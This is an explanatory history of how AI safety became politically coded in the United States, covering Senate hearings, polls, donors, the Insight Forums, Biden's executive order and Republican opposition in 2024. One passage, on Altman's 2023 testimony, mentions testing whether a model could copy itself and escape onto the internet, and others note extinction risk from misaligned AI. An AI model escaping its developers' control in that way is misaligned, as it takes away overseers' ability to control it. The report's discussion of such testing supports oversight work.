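# How AI safety's partisan coding in the United States changed from the 2010s to 2025

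## The years before 2022, when neither party claimed the issue

AI safety is work and advocacy aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including loss of human control over AI systems and catastrophic misuse. In the United States, it began as the concern of a few researchers and donors, and hardly any elected officials had a position on it through most of the 2010s. By 2025, Congress was fighting over whether states could regulate AI at all, and Republicans disagreed with one another on the question.

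Partisan coding is the perception that holding a view on an issue marks a person as a Democrat or a Republican. Many American political issues are coded this way. Someone who hears a stranger call for stricter gun laws, for example, can probably guess how the stranger votes. Partisan coding matters to advocates because politicians find it hard to support something that their own voters see as the other party's project.

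A perception of this kind is difficult to measure directly, so the evidence has to come from three places:

- What politicians do. This covers votes, bills, hearings and public statements, and from 2022 a survey of local officials.
- What voters tell pollsters. The usual figure is the partisan gap, which here means the Republican percentage minus the Democratic percentage on the same survey answer.
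- Who speaks and pays for AI safety. Advocates and donors have politics of their own, and a cause can pick up a party label from the company it keeps.

These can come apart. A party's voters may worry about AI while its senators vote against regulating it.

AI safety is also easy to confuse with AI ethics, which is work on present harms of AI such as bias, discrimination and surveillance, and which people in US politics associate with the left. A typical AI ethics problem is an algorithm that screens out job applicants by race, while a typical AI safety problem is a system running critical infrastructure that fails and kills a large part of humanity. A voter can care about either without caring about the other, but most poll questions are about "AI" in general. A respondent may be thinking of driverless cars, lost jobs or a film, so a party difference in the answers is weak evidence of a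 party difference over catastrophic risk.

### The Cruz hearing of 2016

On November 30, 2016, three weeks after Donald Trump first won the presidency, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired a subcommittee hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence." His office, in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, described it as the first hearing in Congress focused solely on AI. Gary Peters of Michigan was the subcommittee's senior Democrat. The witnesses included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Greg Brockman, co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory.

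Cruz devoted most of his opening statement to AI's benefits: earlier diagnosis of disease, smarter traffic management, and a forecast by the consultancy Accenture that AI could double annual economic growth rates by 2035. He also mentioned workplace changes and privacy. His main worry was that China, Russia or another government might overtake the United States, with consequences for national security. He asked Congress only to start learning about the technology and make sure the country stayed ahead, and he proposed no rules, agencies or spending. Other members of the subcommittee shared his concern about keeping the American lead, according to the Computing Research Association's account, *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016).

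Catastrophic risk came up mostly as a joke. According to Route Fifty, Cruz asked the panel whether anyone knew "when Skynet goes online," a reference to the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. Horvitz answered that nothing like Skynet was close to possible with current technology, but that it would help to work early on basic questions, such as how to stop systems from changing their own programming. AI safety researchers were already studying that problem, and his remark drew no visible partisan reaction.

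Brockman, in the written *Statement of Greg Brockman*, had a longer list of requests than Cruz, under three headings:

- Research. He wanted the government to maintain or increase its funding of basic AI research, which stood at about $1.1 billion a year in unclassified spending, and to help universities keep academics whom companies were hiring away.
- Measurement. He wanted public competitions modeled on the Pentagon's self-driving car races, and he wanted officials to monitor the field, forecast its progress and predict when significant applications would arrive.
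- Coordination on safety, security and ethics. He compared AI with the internet, whose builders had added security as an afterthought, and cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," a research agenda that OpenAI staff had written with colleagues at Stanford, Berkeley and Google.

The safety request, the least demanding of the three, was for regular meetings at which officials would tell companies what they needed to know. Brockman did not ask for licensing, mandatory tests or any other limit on developers. Like Cruz, he ended by stressing the need for American leadership.

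The hearing also shows how similar the parties' positions were. The Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee's notice, *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016), introduced the subject by citing a report that the Obama White House had published on October 12, with 23 policy recommendations. Brockman endorsed several of them at the hearing, including building a federal workforce with diverse perspectives on AI and having the government closely monitor the technology's progress. The first Trump administration then took a largely similar approach. An executive order of February 2019 told agencies to prioritize AI research, give researchers more access to federal data and computing power, and help develop technical standards. Another, in December 2020, set principles for the government's own use of AI, including safety and accountability. The Trump orders put more emphasis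 on removing barriers to the technology, but neither administration imposed safety requirements on the companies building advanced systems.

Nobody had to choose a side on AI safety in these years because nobody had proposed a measure that would cost a company money or take power from a state. The lack of a partisan divide therefore doesn't show that the parties agreed. Cruz and Brockman gave up nothing by what they said in 2016, and both went on to oppose state AI laws in 2025.

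### What voters thought in 2018

The best early evidence on voters comes from *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020), by two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University. They used the polling firm YouGov to survey 2,000 American adults between June 6 and 14, 2018. They gave respondents a short definition of AI with five everyday applications, such as translation or blocking spam, then asked whether they supported developing AI.

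The Centre for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that 41% of respondents supported developing AI, 22% opposed it, 28% were neutral and 10% did not know. Being a Democrat rather than a Republican predicted more support, as did being young, male, college-educated, well paid, non-religious or experienced in programming. Zhang and Dafoe put all these traits into a single regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant, so the party difference was not just a result of Democrats having more degrees. If AI had any partisan lean in 2018, it was that Democrats favored developing it slightly more.

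Caution was much more widespread than enthusiasm. When Zhang and Dafoe asked whether AI, robots or both "require careful management," 82% agreed and 6% disagreed. But legislators could learn almost nothing from this result, because someone could agree with such a mild statement and still oppose every proposed bill.

The same survey had a question much closer to AI safety. It asked about developing "high-level machine intelligence," which Zhang and Dafoe described as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Support was lower, at 31%, with 27% opposed. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that this time the difference between Republicans and Democrats was not statistically significant, though Republicans were more supportive than independents and people outside the main parties. Zhang and Dafoe warned against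 making much of any of these party results, since the differences were small and the margins of error wide. Of all respondents, 34% expected the technology to be harmful on balance, including 12% who thought it could be extremely bad, possibly to the point of human extinction.

Democrats were more favorable than Republicans toward AI in general, but when the same people were asked about very advanced AI in the same week, their answers showed no clear party difference. Answers to the general question were therefore a misleading guide to partisan opinion on catastrophic risk.

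Zhang and Dafoe also asked about 13 specific problems that AI might cause, with each respondent rating five of them for likelihood and importance. Data privacy, cyberattacks, surveillance and online manipulation ranked highest, above the safety problems. "Value alignment," the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values, was in a middle group with bias in hiring. The failure of critical AI systems, described in the questionnaire as something that might kill a tenth of humanity or more, was in the lowest group for likelihood, along with bias in criminal justice. The public evidently did not separate ethics problems from safety problems. The researchers did notice differences by age and technical training. Older people rated nearly every problem as more important, and people with computing or engineering degrees rated every problem as less important.

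Some AI ethics issues, however, had already become partisan. Zhang and Dafoe noted that Democrats were much more opposed than Republicans to police use of facial recognition, and that the states and cities adopting or proposing moratoriums on it were heavily Democratic. They also described how Google set up an AI ethics board that dissolved after employees and outside groups protested the inclusion of a drone company's chief executive and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. The episode gave Republicans who followed it some reason to see "AI ethics" as a Democratic cause, but nothing comparable had yet happened to AI safety.

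### The politics of the advocates and their funders

The people who cared about catastrophic risk from AI in these years were not politically representative of the country. Many came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and that came to treat AI risk as one of its main causes. In the movement's own 2022 survey, about 77% of the 3,567 respondents placed themselves on the left or center-left and about 3% on the right, a slightly more left-leaning result than in 2019. The survey is only a proxy for the politics of Americans who cared about AI risk, since respondents chose to take part, many lived outside the United States, and plenty worked on global poverty or animal welfare. But a ratio of roughly 25 to 1 is too lopsided for those problems to explain.

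The online "rationalist" community, which overlaps with effective altruism but began worrying about AI earlier, had a somewhat different political mix. In a 2014 poll, 39% of its members described themselves as social democratic, 28% as liberal and 25% as libertarian. Early AI safety therefore had some supporters outside the left, though it had few ordinary conservatives.

One of AI safety's first big donors was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and a Republican. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, is among the oldest organizations in the field. In May 2007, MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, announced a $400,000 matching campaign. Thiel backed the campaign, which was to pay for research on "safe, stable self-improving systems," according to Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007). The Center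 for Public Integrity has described Thiel as a libertarian-leaning Republican, and he gave $2.6 million to a political committee supporting Ron Paul's bid for the Republican presidential nomination.

That foothold shrank. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, lists the Thiel Foundation as a past donor with a total of $1,627,000 and Open Philanthropy as a recent donor with $15.9 million, nearly ten times as much. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* describes Open Philanthropy as a joint initiative with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, who are large Democratic donors. Good Ventures also helped pay for Zhang and Dafoe's survey. Other money came from people with no obvious place in American party politics, such as Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who gave $5.4 million.

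Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective altruist, brought this world into electoral politics. He was one of the largest donors to Joe Biden's 2020 campaign, HuffPost reported, and federal records showed that he gave more than $40 million under his own name in 2022, according to Blockworks' *New indictment alleges Sam Bankman-Fried gave more than $100M to politicians*. His most conspicuous project was backing Carrick Flynn in the Democratic primary for Oregon's new 6th congressional district. Flynn had worked on AI policy at Oxford, and Zhang and Dafoe thank him in their paper for his comments. By late April 2022, no other congressional candidate had attracted half as much outside spending as Flynn, OPB (2022) reported.

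Flynn was running to prevent another pandemic, his campaign manager told Willamette Week (2022), a Portland newspaper. He did not run on AI. Bankman-Fried's political committee spent more than $11 million of the roughly $14 million that went into the race on Flynn's behalf, which Willamette Week calculated as over $1,200 per vote. Flynn lost to Andrea Salinas, a state representative, by about two to one. Oregon Democrats learned something about cryptocurrency money from the race but almost nothing about AI safety, so it probably did little to tie the issue to either party. Still, when the advocates first wanted one of their own in Congress, they turned to a Democratic primary, with the support of House Majority PAC, a committee devoted to electing House Democrats.

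Prosecutors later alleged that Bankman-Fried also had colleagues make donations for him because he did not want to be known as a left-leaning partisan or visibly linked to the right, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sam Bankman-Fried prosecutors allege plot to shape crypto policy* (2023). Roll Call reported that Ryan Salame, an FTX executive, gave at least $23.7 million in the two years before the 2022 midterms, nearly all of it to support Republicans, while Nishad Singh, the head of engineering, gave $8.3 million that favored Democrats. The combined FTX donations were far more balanced between the parties than Bankman-Fried's public image suggested. But prosecutors said the donations were meant partly to raise FTX's profile and win favorable legislation, so they are poor evidence of how an AI safety donor would have divided the same sum.

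### Whether "apolitical" is the right word

AI safety was apolitical in this period only in the sense that no party had a position on it that a voter could have named. Its supporters leaned heavily to the left. Even before ChatGPT existed, voters were divided by party on the wider question of whether government should regulate new technology.

For *AI and Human Enhancement* (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022), the Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 adults in November 2021 about six technologies. Three were uses of AI: facial recognition by police, algorithms that look for false information on social media, and driverless cars. The others were brain implants, gene editing of babies, and robotic exoskeletons for manual workers. For each, respondents said whether they worried more that government would go too far in regulating it or not far enough. Majorities of Republicans feared too much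 regulation and majorities of Democrats too little. On average, 61% of Republicans said "too far" and 64% of Democrats said "not far enough," according to NHPR's *Here's how Americans view facial recognition and driverless cars* (2022). The parties differed even on exoskeletons, which were not a major culture-war subject, with 67% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats choosing "too far."

The split appeared on gene editing and exoskeletons as well as driverless cars, which suggests that people's answers reflected their views of government more than their views of AI. Wording also mattered a great deal. When Rainie and colleagues asked whether driverless cars should meet higher testing standards than ordinary vehicles, 87% said yes, which would be impossible without large majorities in both parties. A proposal to test dangerous AI systems could therefore seem like common sense or federal overreach,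 depending on who described it.

The Pew Research Center found, however, that from 2021 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Democrats were more likely to feel concern and excitement equally, or to be more excited than concerned (Tech Brew, 2025). Republican voters were thus more uneasy about AI than Democratic voters but less willing to have government regulate it. Advocates of binding limits on advanced AI needed voters who were uneasy about the technology and willing to regulate it, and neither party's voters were both.

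## The 2023 Senate hearing and forums

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people soon tried a system that could write essays and computer code. In March 2023, an open letter called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, reported nearly 34,000 signatures by December. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, as did two prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Senators of both parties brought up the letter in the months that followed.

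### Altman's testimony in May 2023

On May 16, 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor known for his criticism of current AI. The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

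In 2016, Brockman had asked the Senate for research money, public competitions and regular meetings. Altman asked senators to regulate his company. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted two or three reforms from each witness in plain English, and Altman gave him these:

- A licensing agency. It would license any AI project above a certain level of capability, and could take the license away from a company that broke safety standards.
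- Tests for dangerous capabilities. A model would have to pass specific tests before release. Altman's example was checking whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet.
- Independent audits. Outside experts, in addition to the company and the agency, would check whether a model met the standards.

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where the licensing requirement should begin. Altman said that a threshold of computing power would be the easiest to write into law, but he preferred one that depended on what a model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted lighter rules for start-ups, researchers and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify. (By 2025 he no longer supported government approval before release.)

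The senators' reactions did not follow party lines. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, the full committee's senior Republican, was among the strongest supporters of a new agency. He compared AI with nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a license. When Montgomery said that existing regulators could handle most of the problems, Graham told her he couldn't understand how anyone could think such a technology didn't need an agency. Hawley expected the industry to capture any new agency, and proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies. Blumenthal also had doubts, saying that if regulators lacked money and scientific expertise, the companies could "run circles around them."

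Kennedy feared both an AI catastrophe and harmful regulation. He asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that Congress might regulate it anyway and do damage, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology to kill everyone. Marcus suggested a safety review like the one for new drugs. Kennedy called it a good idea but said he wasn't sure he agreed with it.

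Dick Durbin of Illinois, the committee's Democratic chair, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them." He contrasted this with social media, where Congress had protected young companies through Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. Graham, Hawley and several Democrats also objected to that protection, and this did more to unite the subcommittee than any shared view of advanced AI.

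The hearing dealt only briefly with catastrophic risk. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered mostly about jobs, until Marcus pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear. The dangers Hawley listed were job losses, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behavior and opinions, and damage to elections. He pressed the witnesses on the six-month pause, but no senator endorsed it. Blumenthal warned that foreign adversaries would not stop, and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said that nobody was going to pause.

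### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

The subcommittee called Bengio and Russell as witnesses in July, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2023). In early September, Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a comprehensive AI law. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists the outline's five parts as licensing by an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harms, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

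The outline combined the license that Altman and Graham wanted with the lawsuits that Hawley wanted. Companies would have needed a license for "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and for models in high-risk uses such as facial recognition, according to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models* (2023). People could have sued companies over privacy breaches, civil rights violations and other harms, and Section 230 would not have shielded the companies, according to Conventus Law. Akin's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) adds that the senators wanted export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models from hostile countries.

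This outline was much more demanding than anything politicians had proposed in 2016, and Hawley, a conservative Republican, co-sponsored it. It also placed AI safety and AI ethics under one license. Democrats and Republicans had already disagreed about facial recognition in the 2018 survey, but Hawley was now willing to regulate it alongside GPT-4. Inside Global Tech reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year. The outline committed only its sponsors, and Congress did not enact it.

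### The Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic majority leader, thought AI was moving too fast for ordinary committee hearings alone. Between September 13 and December 6, 2023, he hosted nine "AI Insight Forums" with Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. More than 150 experts took part, according to the Senate AI Working Group's *AI Roadmap*, which the four senators published in spring 2024. The topics included innovation, jobs, elections, copyright and national security.

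The forums took place behind closed doors. Young later said the absence of cameras made the conversations candid, though it also let senators hear proposals without taking a public position on them. Miller reported that before the seventh forum, Young said he had "expected more disagreement" about the role of government and the protection of workers.

The eighth forum, on the morning of December 6, was about "doomsday scenarios." In his *Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer set aside an hour for long-term risks and an hour for solutions. He asked about AI that might help someone create a deadly new pathogen, or that might surpass the smartest humans, and about whether other countries would slow down if the United States did. Then he gave each of the 17 participants up to thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)," the probability they assigned to catastrophe from AI, and their "p(hope)."

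Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, gave a double-digit figure. Russell rejected the question because the outcome depended on what people decided to do. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at a technology policy think tank, considered the risk comparable to other hypothetical dangers, such as a particle accelerator creating a black hole.

The written statements show the participants' disagreements more clearly. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) wanted companies to demonstrate that a potentially catastrophic system would be safe before they fully trained or deployed it, much as drug companies must do for a drug. He also wanted regulators to have an off-switch. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) went further, writing that if developers built smarter-than-human AI before anyone knew how to align it with human interests,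 the most likely result was human extinction. He asked for a federal office with the power to license the most advanced development, a registry of AI chips, and an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, thought the greater danger was "AI Doomerism". He argued in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that licensing would let the largest companies shut out start-ups, and that heavy regulation would hand the American lead to China. Andrew Ng, who runs an AI investment fund, similarly wrote of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023).

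Open-source AI was one of the main disputes. Casado argued that publishing a model makes it safer, because thousands of outsiders can find and fix its flaws. Bengio replied, in effect, that once a dangerous model is on countless machines, no government can know where it is or what people are doing with it, so a regulator should decide whether the company may publish it. Casado also wrote that the industry had solved the "black box" problem, meaning that engineers could now explain how models reached their conclusions. Bourgon wrote that nobody really understood how the systems worked. Casado's claim was too strong, since no method available in 2023 could fully explain a large model's answers.

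None of these disagreements was between Democrats and Republicans. Russell told Miller that the participants who put their p(doom) at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Russell was not a neutral observer, and there is no public transcript to check his claim against, but Casado and Ng fit the description. The forum is weaker evidence about the Senate as a whole, because the only senators who attended any of it, apart from the hosts, were two Democrats, Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California.

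In his *Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer listed four points on which he thought everyone could agree:

- AI had enormous potential, along with immediate and long-term risks.
- Competition from open-source developers could help safety, if the leading companies took a more open approach.
- The government had to create and enforce guardrails, so that unscrupulous companies did not start a race to the bottom.
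- Alignment research was key to reducing existential risk, and the federal government should help make sure that it happened quickly.

The Senate's most powerful member was now discussing existential risk as a matter for government. But his list left out licensing and any requirement to prove safety, the measures Bengio and Bourgon most wanted.

Young was more cautious. He told reporters that there were "many gradations" between doomsday and no doomsday, and that Congress needed a way to measure them, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*. Three months later, Casado interviewed him at an Andreessen Horowitz event for *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young* (2024). Young said AI "isn't a particularly partisan issue" and that his colleagues had accepted the need for regulation, provided it had a light touch, a position that was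 popular with that audience. He rated the chance of catastrophe as low but real, and wanted to study it before taking costly action. He also said that the forums had helped restrain colleagues who might have been ready to regulate aggressively, which suggests that he and Schumer had different hopes for the forums.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) shows how far the change in mood reached outside Washington. For the paper, the polling organization CivicPulse asked random samples of elected county, municipal and township officials, 524 in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, whether they agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government."

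| Officials who agreed | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Partisan gap | −32 points | −16 points |

Support rose by 25 points among Republicans and 9 among Democrats, which halved the gap between the parties. By 2023, most Republican officials wanted the government to regulate AI.

The overall rise is more certain than the narrowing of the partisan gap. Hatz and colleagues tested whether Republicans had moved more than Democrats and found no statistically significant difference, so the smaller gap could be partly due to chance. They also surveyed different people each year, so they can't show that any individual official changed their mind.

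Democratic and Republican officials had similar expectations of AI's effects in most areas, but Republicans were less supportive of many specific policies, including rules to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair." Officials' support for regulation in general had grown, but their support for specific policies, which are what legislatures vote on, did not change significantly between the two years.

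### Why no law followed

Some Republicans had opposed new rules from the start. Cruz, by then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, said in June 2023 that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI, according to Nextgov's *Congress 'doesn't know what the hell it's doing' in AI regulation* (2023). He concluded that Congress should hold back, whereas Graham had started from much the same premise and decided that the country needed an agency smarter than Congress.

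On September 12, the day before the first forum, Cruz warned against a "new regulatory superstructure" in a statement that the Senate Commerce Committee released. In the text posted by Vote Smart, he called guardrails "pseudo-regulations disguised as safety measures" and said he had trouble seeing misinformation, discrimination and security problems as existential risks. Two of those three are AI ethics issues, and few AI safety advocates would have called them existential either. Cruz treated safety and ethics as a single case for regulation, which he rejected.

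Other Republicans wanted a milder law. In November, John Thune of South Dakota told the Senate about a bill he had introduced with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that combined transparency for consumers with rules based on a system's level of risk. He argued in the Congressional Record (2023) that Congress should set AI policy because a new administration could otherwise change it, leaving companies uncertain.

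The number of AI-related bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, according to Hatz and colleagues. Although the four forum hosts, writing as the Senate AI Working Group, noted "broad bipartisan interest in AI," none of the bills became a comprehensive law, and Hatz and colleagues describe a lack of consensus in Congress as the biggest obstacle. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023 and enacted 14.

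The main federal policy came from President Biden instead. On October 30, 2023, he signed Executive Order 14110, which set new safety and security standards and protections for citizens and workers. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share their safety test results. Bengio called this an important first step but noted that it did not impose controls. The order required companies to report a dangerous model but not to get a license before releasing it.

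The order was therefore weaker than the outline Hawley had co-written seven weeks earlier. But a Democratic president had issued it alone, and it dealt with discrimination as well as catastrophic risk. No Republican in Congress had voted for it or had any stake in defending it. The next president could revoke it with a signature, and in 2024 the Republican Party promised to do so.

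## The 2024 election and the tech right's move to Trump

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, less than two months after Biden signed his order, Donald Trump promised to cancel it on his first day back in office and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech, The Washington Times (2024) reported. By the summer of 2024, some of the country's best-known technology investors were also arguing against the order. They belonged to what became known as the tech right, a group of technology investors, founders and political allies who backed Trump in 2024 and mostly oppose AI regulation.

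### Andreessen's manifesto and the "Little Tech Agenda"

Marc Andreessen, who made his name with the Netscape web browser, co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm where Casado is a partner. On October 16, 2023, two weeks before Biden signed the order, he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a long statement of belief in technology and markets. Andreessen (2023) argued that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder." He also described a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology, and listed "existential risk," "tech ethics," "trust and safety" and "sustainability" among its names. Like Cruz a month earlier, he treated AI safety and AI ethics as one opponent.

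The manifesto did not endorse a party. Andreessen wrote that techno-optimism was not a political philosophy and that its supporters could be on the left or the right. He took part in Senator Chuck Schumer's second Insight Forum. *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Schumer's office, also includes statements from the president of the NAACP and a director from the AFL-CIO. In a later interview with the Hoover Institution, Andreessen agreed that he had supported Bill Clinton, Al Gore, John Kerry, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton for president, with a "brief detour" to Mitt Romney in 2012.

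On July 5, 2024, Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz published *The Little Tech Agenda*, a political program for start-ups, which they called "Little Tech" (Andreessen and Horowitz 2024). It listed six complaints about the federal government. One was that regulators were getting approval to use investigations and threats against AI companies, as they had against cryptocurrency companies. The others were about the treatment of cryptocurrency, pressure on banks to drop certain start-ups, blocked acquisitions, government contracts that favored large firms, and a proposed tax on unrealized gains. Andreessen and Horowitz said they would support or oppose politicians regardless of party.

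The firm's spending suggests that AI was not its main concern. Karpf (2024), in *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, wrote that the firm had put nearly $50 million into political committees since the previous December, most of it into Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main committee. Karpf is a hostile critic of the firm, but the firm's own list of complaints supports the same conclusion, since only one of the six was about AI.

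### Why the investors endorsed Trump

Eleven days later, the two founders endorsed Trump on their podcast, in an episode that Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Trump Vs. Biden*, presented as a comparison of the candidates' technology policies. Hetzner (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, reported three main reasons:

- Taxes. Biden's Treasury had proposed a 25% annual tax on the unrealized gains of people worth more than $100 million. A founder whose company rose in value on paper would have owed cash. Andreessen called this "the final straw" and said it would end venture capital.
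- AI. Andreessen said that Biden's order would hand the technology to a few large companies, creating an "OPEC of AI."
- Cryptocurrency. They accused Biden's financial regulators of trying to crush the industry through case-by-case enforcement.

Andreessen also said White House officials had told him they could classify whole areas of mathematics if AI research went in a bad direction, as the government had once done with nuclear physics. This claim rests on his own account of the conversation. He exaggerated the order's effect, since its reporting rules did not stop start-ups from training models.

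Taxes and cryptocurrency might have been enough to win over Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz without AI, so their endorsement of Trump is weak evidence that AI regulation was driving people out of the Democratic Party. Horowitz also wasn't wholly committed to Trump. Fortune (2024) reported in October that he had announced a donation to Kamala Harris's campaign after she replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate, though he said the firm would not change its position while her technology policies were unknown.

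Other prominent supporters included Elon Musk, Shaun Maguire of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, and the investor David Sacks, whose San Francisco fundraiser for Trump raised $12 million, according to Fortune (2024). Hetzner's list also includes Peter Thiel, the early donor to MIRI. Musk had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. At least two people on the tech right had therefore once supported AI safety, and the group never had a single view of catastrophic risk.

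### The Republican platform

In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order" on AI, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology." They would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing," according to the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*.

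Andreessen and Horowitz had made the first of these complaints at length. The second was more about what AI systems say. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk had warned against "woke AI," meaning systems that reflect liberal biases. After the election, Andreessen told The Free Press that censorship through AI was "a million times more dangerous" than censorship on social media. Biden's order covered both this subject and an unrelated one, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, so repealing it would remove both sets of rules.

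Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute who opposes heavy AI regulation, instead called the plank a backlash against a president who had tried to make AI policy alone. On that view, Republicans objected partly to how the policy was made, and might have reacted less strongly to a law that some of them had helped write. The Senate's treatment of the AI Safety Institute that month gives this view some support.

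Voters could now name a Republican position on AI, which they couldn't have done before 2022. Few were likely to look for it, though. Fortune (2024) noted that summer that AI was not yet a top concern for voters.

### How Cruz joined safety to ethics

The US AI Safety Institute was a small body that tested advanced models and wrote voluntary guidelines. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and existed because of Biden's order. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have established the institute in law, so that a new president could not abolish it by revoking the order. GovInfo's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, as the sponsor, and Schumer and four Republicans among the co-sponsors: Todd Young, Marsha Blackburn, Roger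 Wicker and Mike Rounds.

Cruz tried to stop the bill when it came before the Senate Commerce Committee on July 31. He had filed dozens of amendments to the session's bills, including one that would have replaced all of the act's text, Axios (2024) reported. In his opening statement, which the committee published, he said that AI's existential dangers were "all theoretical." He argued that wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate how dangerous their products are, place former employees in government to write the rules, and applaud when Congress creates a new bureaucracy. The rules then keep smaller competitors out, he said, and innovation moves to China.

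This was an argument about regulatory capture, much like Casado's at the Insight Forum, and it did not require any mention of bias. But Cruz listed disinformation, bias, climate change and "the entire annihilation of the human race" in one sentence as things the bureaucracy was meant to prevent. Someone who already thought of bias rules as a left-wing project would conclude that the same people were behind protection against catastrophe.

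Cruz's argument also had some factual basis, since NIST worked on both bias and dangerous capabilities. Its guidance on the risks of generative AI covered misinformation, environmental effects and the amplification of "historical, societal and systemic biases," and Cruz cited these at the session, according to MeriTalk. He then attacked the bill for writing into law "a radical AI Safety Institute" run by White House officials and large technology companies. The institute's work on dangerous capabilities thus took on the reputation of its parent agency's work on bias.

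The committee adopted several of Cruz's amendments. The most important directed the president to bar federal agencies from issuing guidance that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way" or that developers should assess "disparate impact," Transformer reported. Disparate impact is harm that falls more heavily on one group even when a rule treats everyone alike. MeriTalk described a provision against guidance that one race or sex is inherently superior, or that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist. People later remembered these as amendments against "woke" AI. Cruz's published statement did not use that word, though its introduction blamed "the Radical Left," and by 2025 he was accusing the left of using AI regulation to push a "woke social agenda," according to CFO Dive.

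With the ethics language cut back, the committee passed the bill by voice vote, so no count by party exists (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). It also passed a bill on outside evaluation of AI systems and the Thune–Klobuchar bill on risk assessments by voice vote. The only AI bill that needed a recorded vote was the CREATE AI Act, which passed 19 to 7 and would have given researchers access to computing power and data. A week later, in *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill* (2024), Senator Marsha Blackburn's office promoted the first bill, including its authorization of the institute, as a way to keep America's lead.

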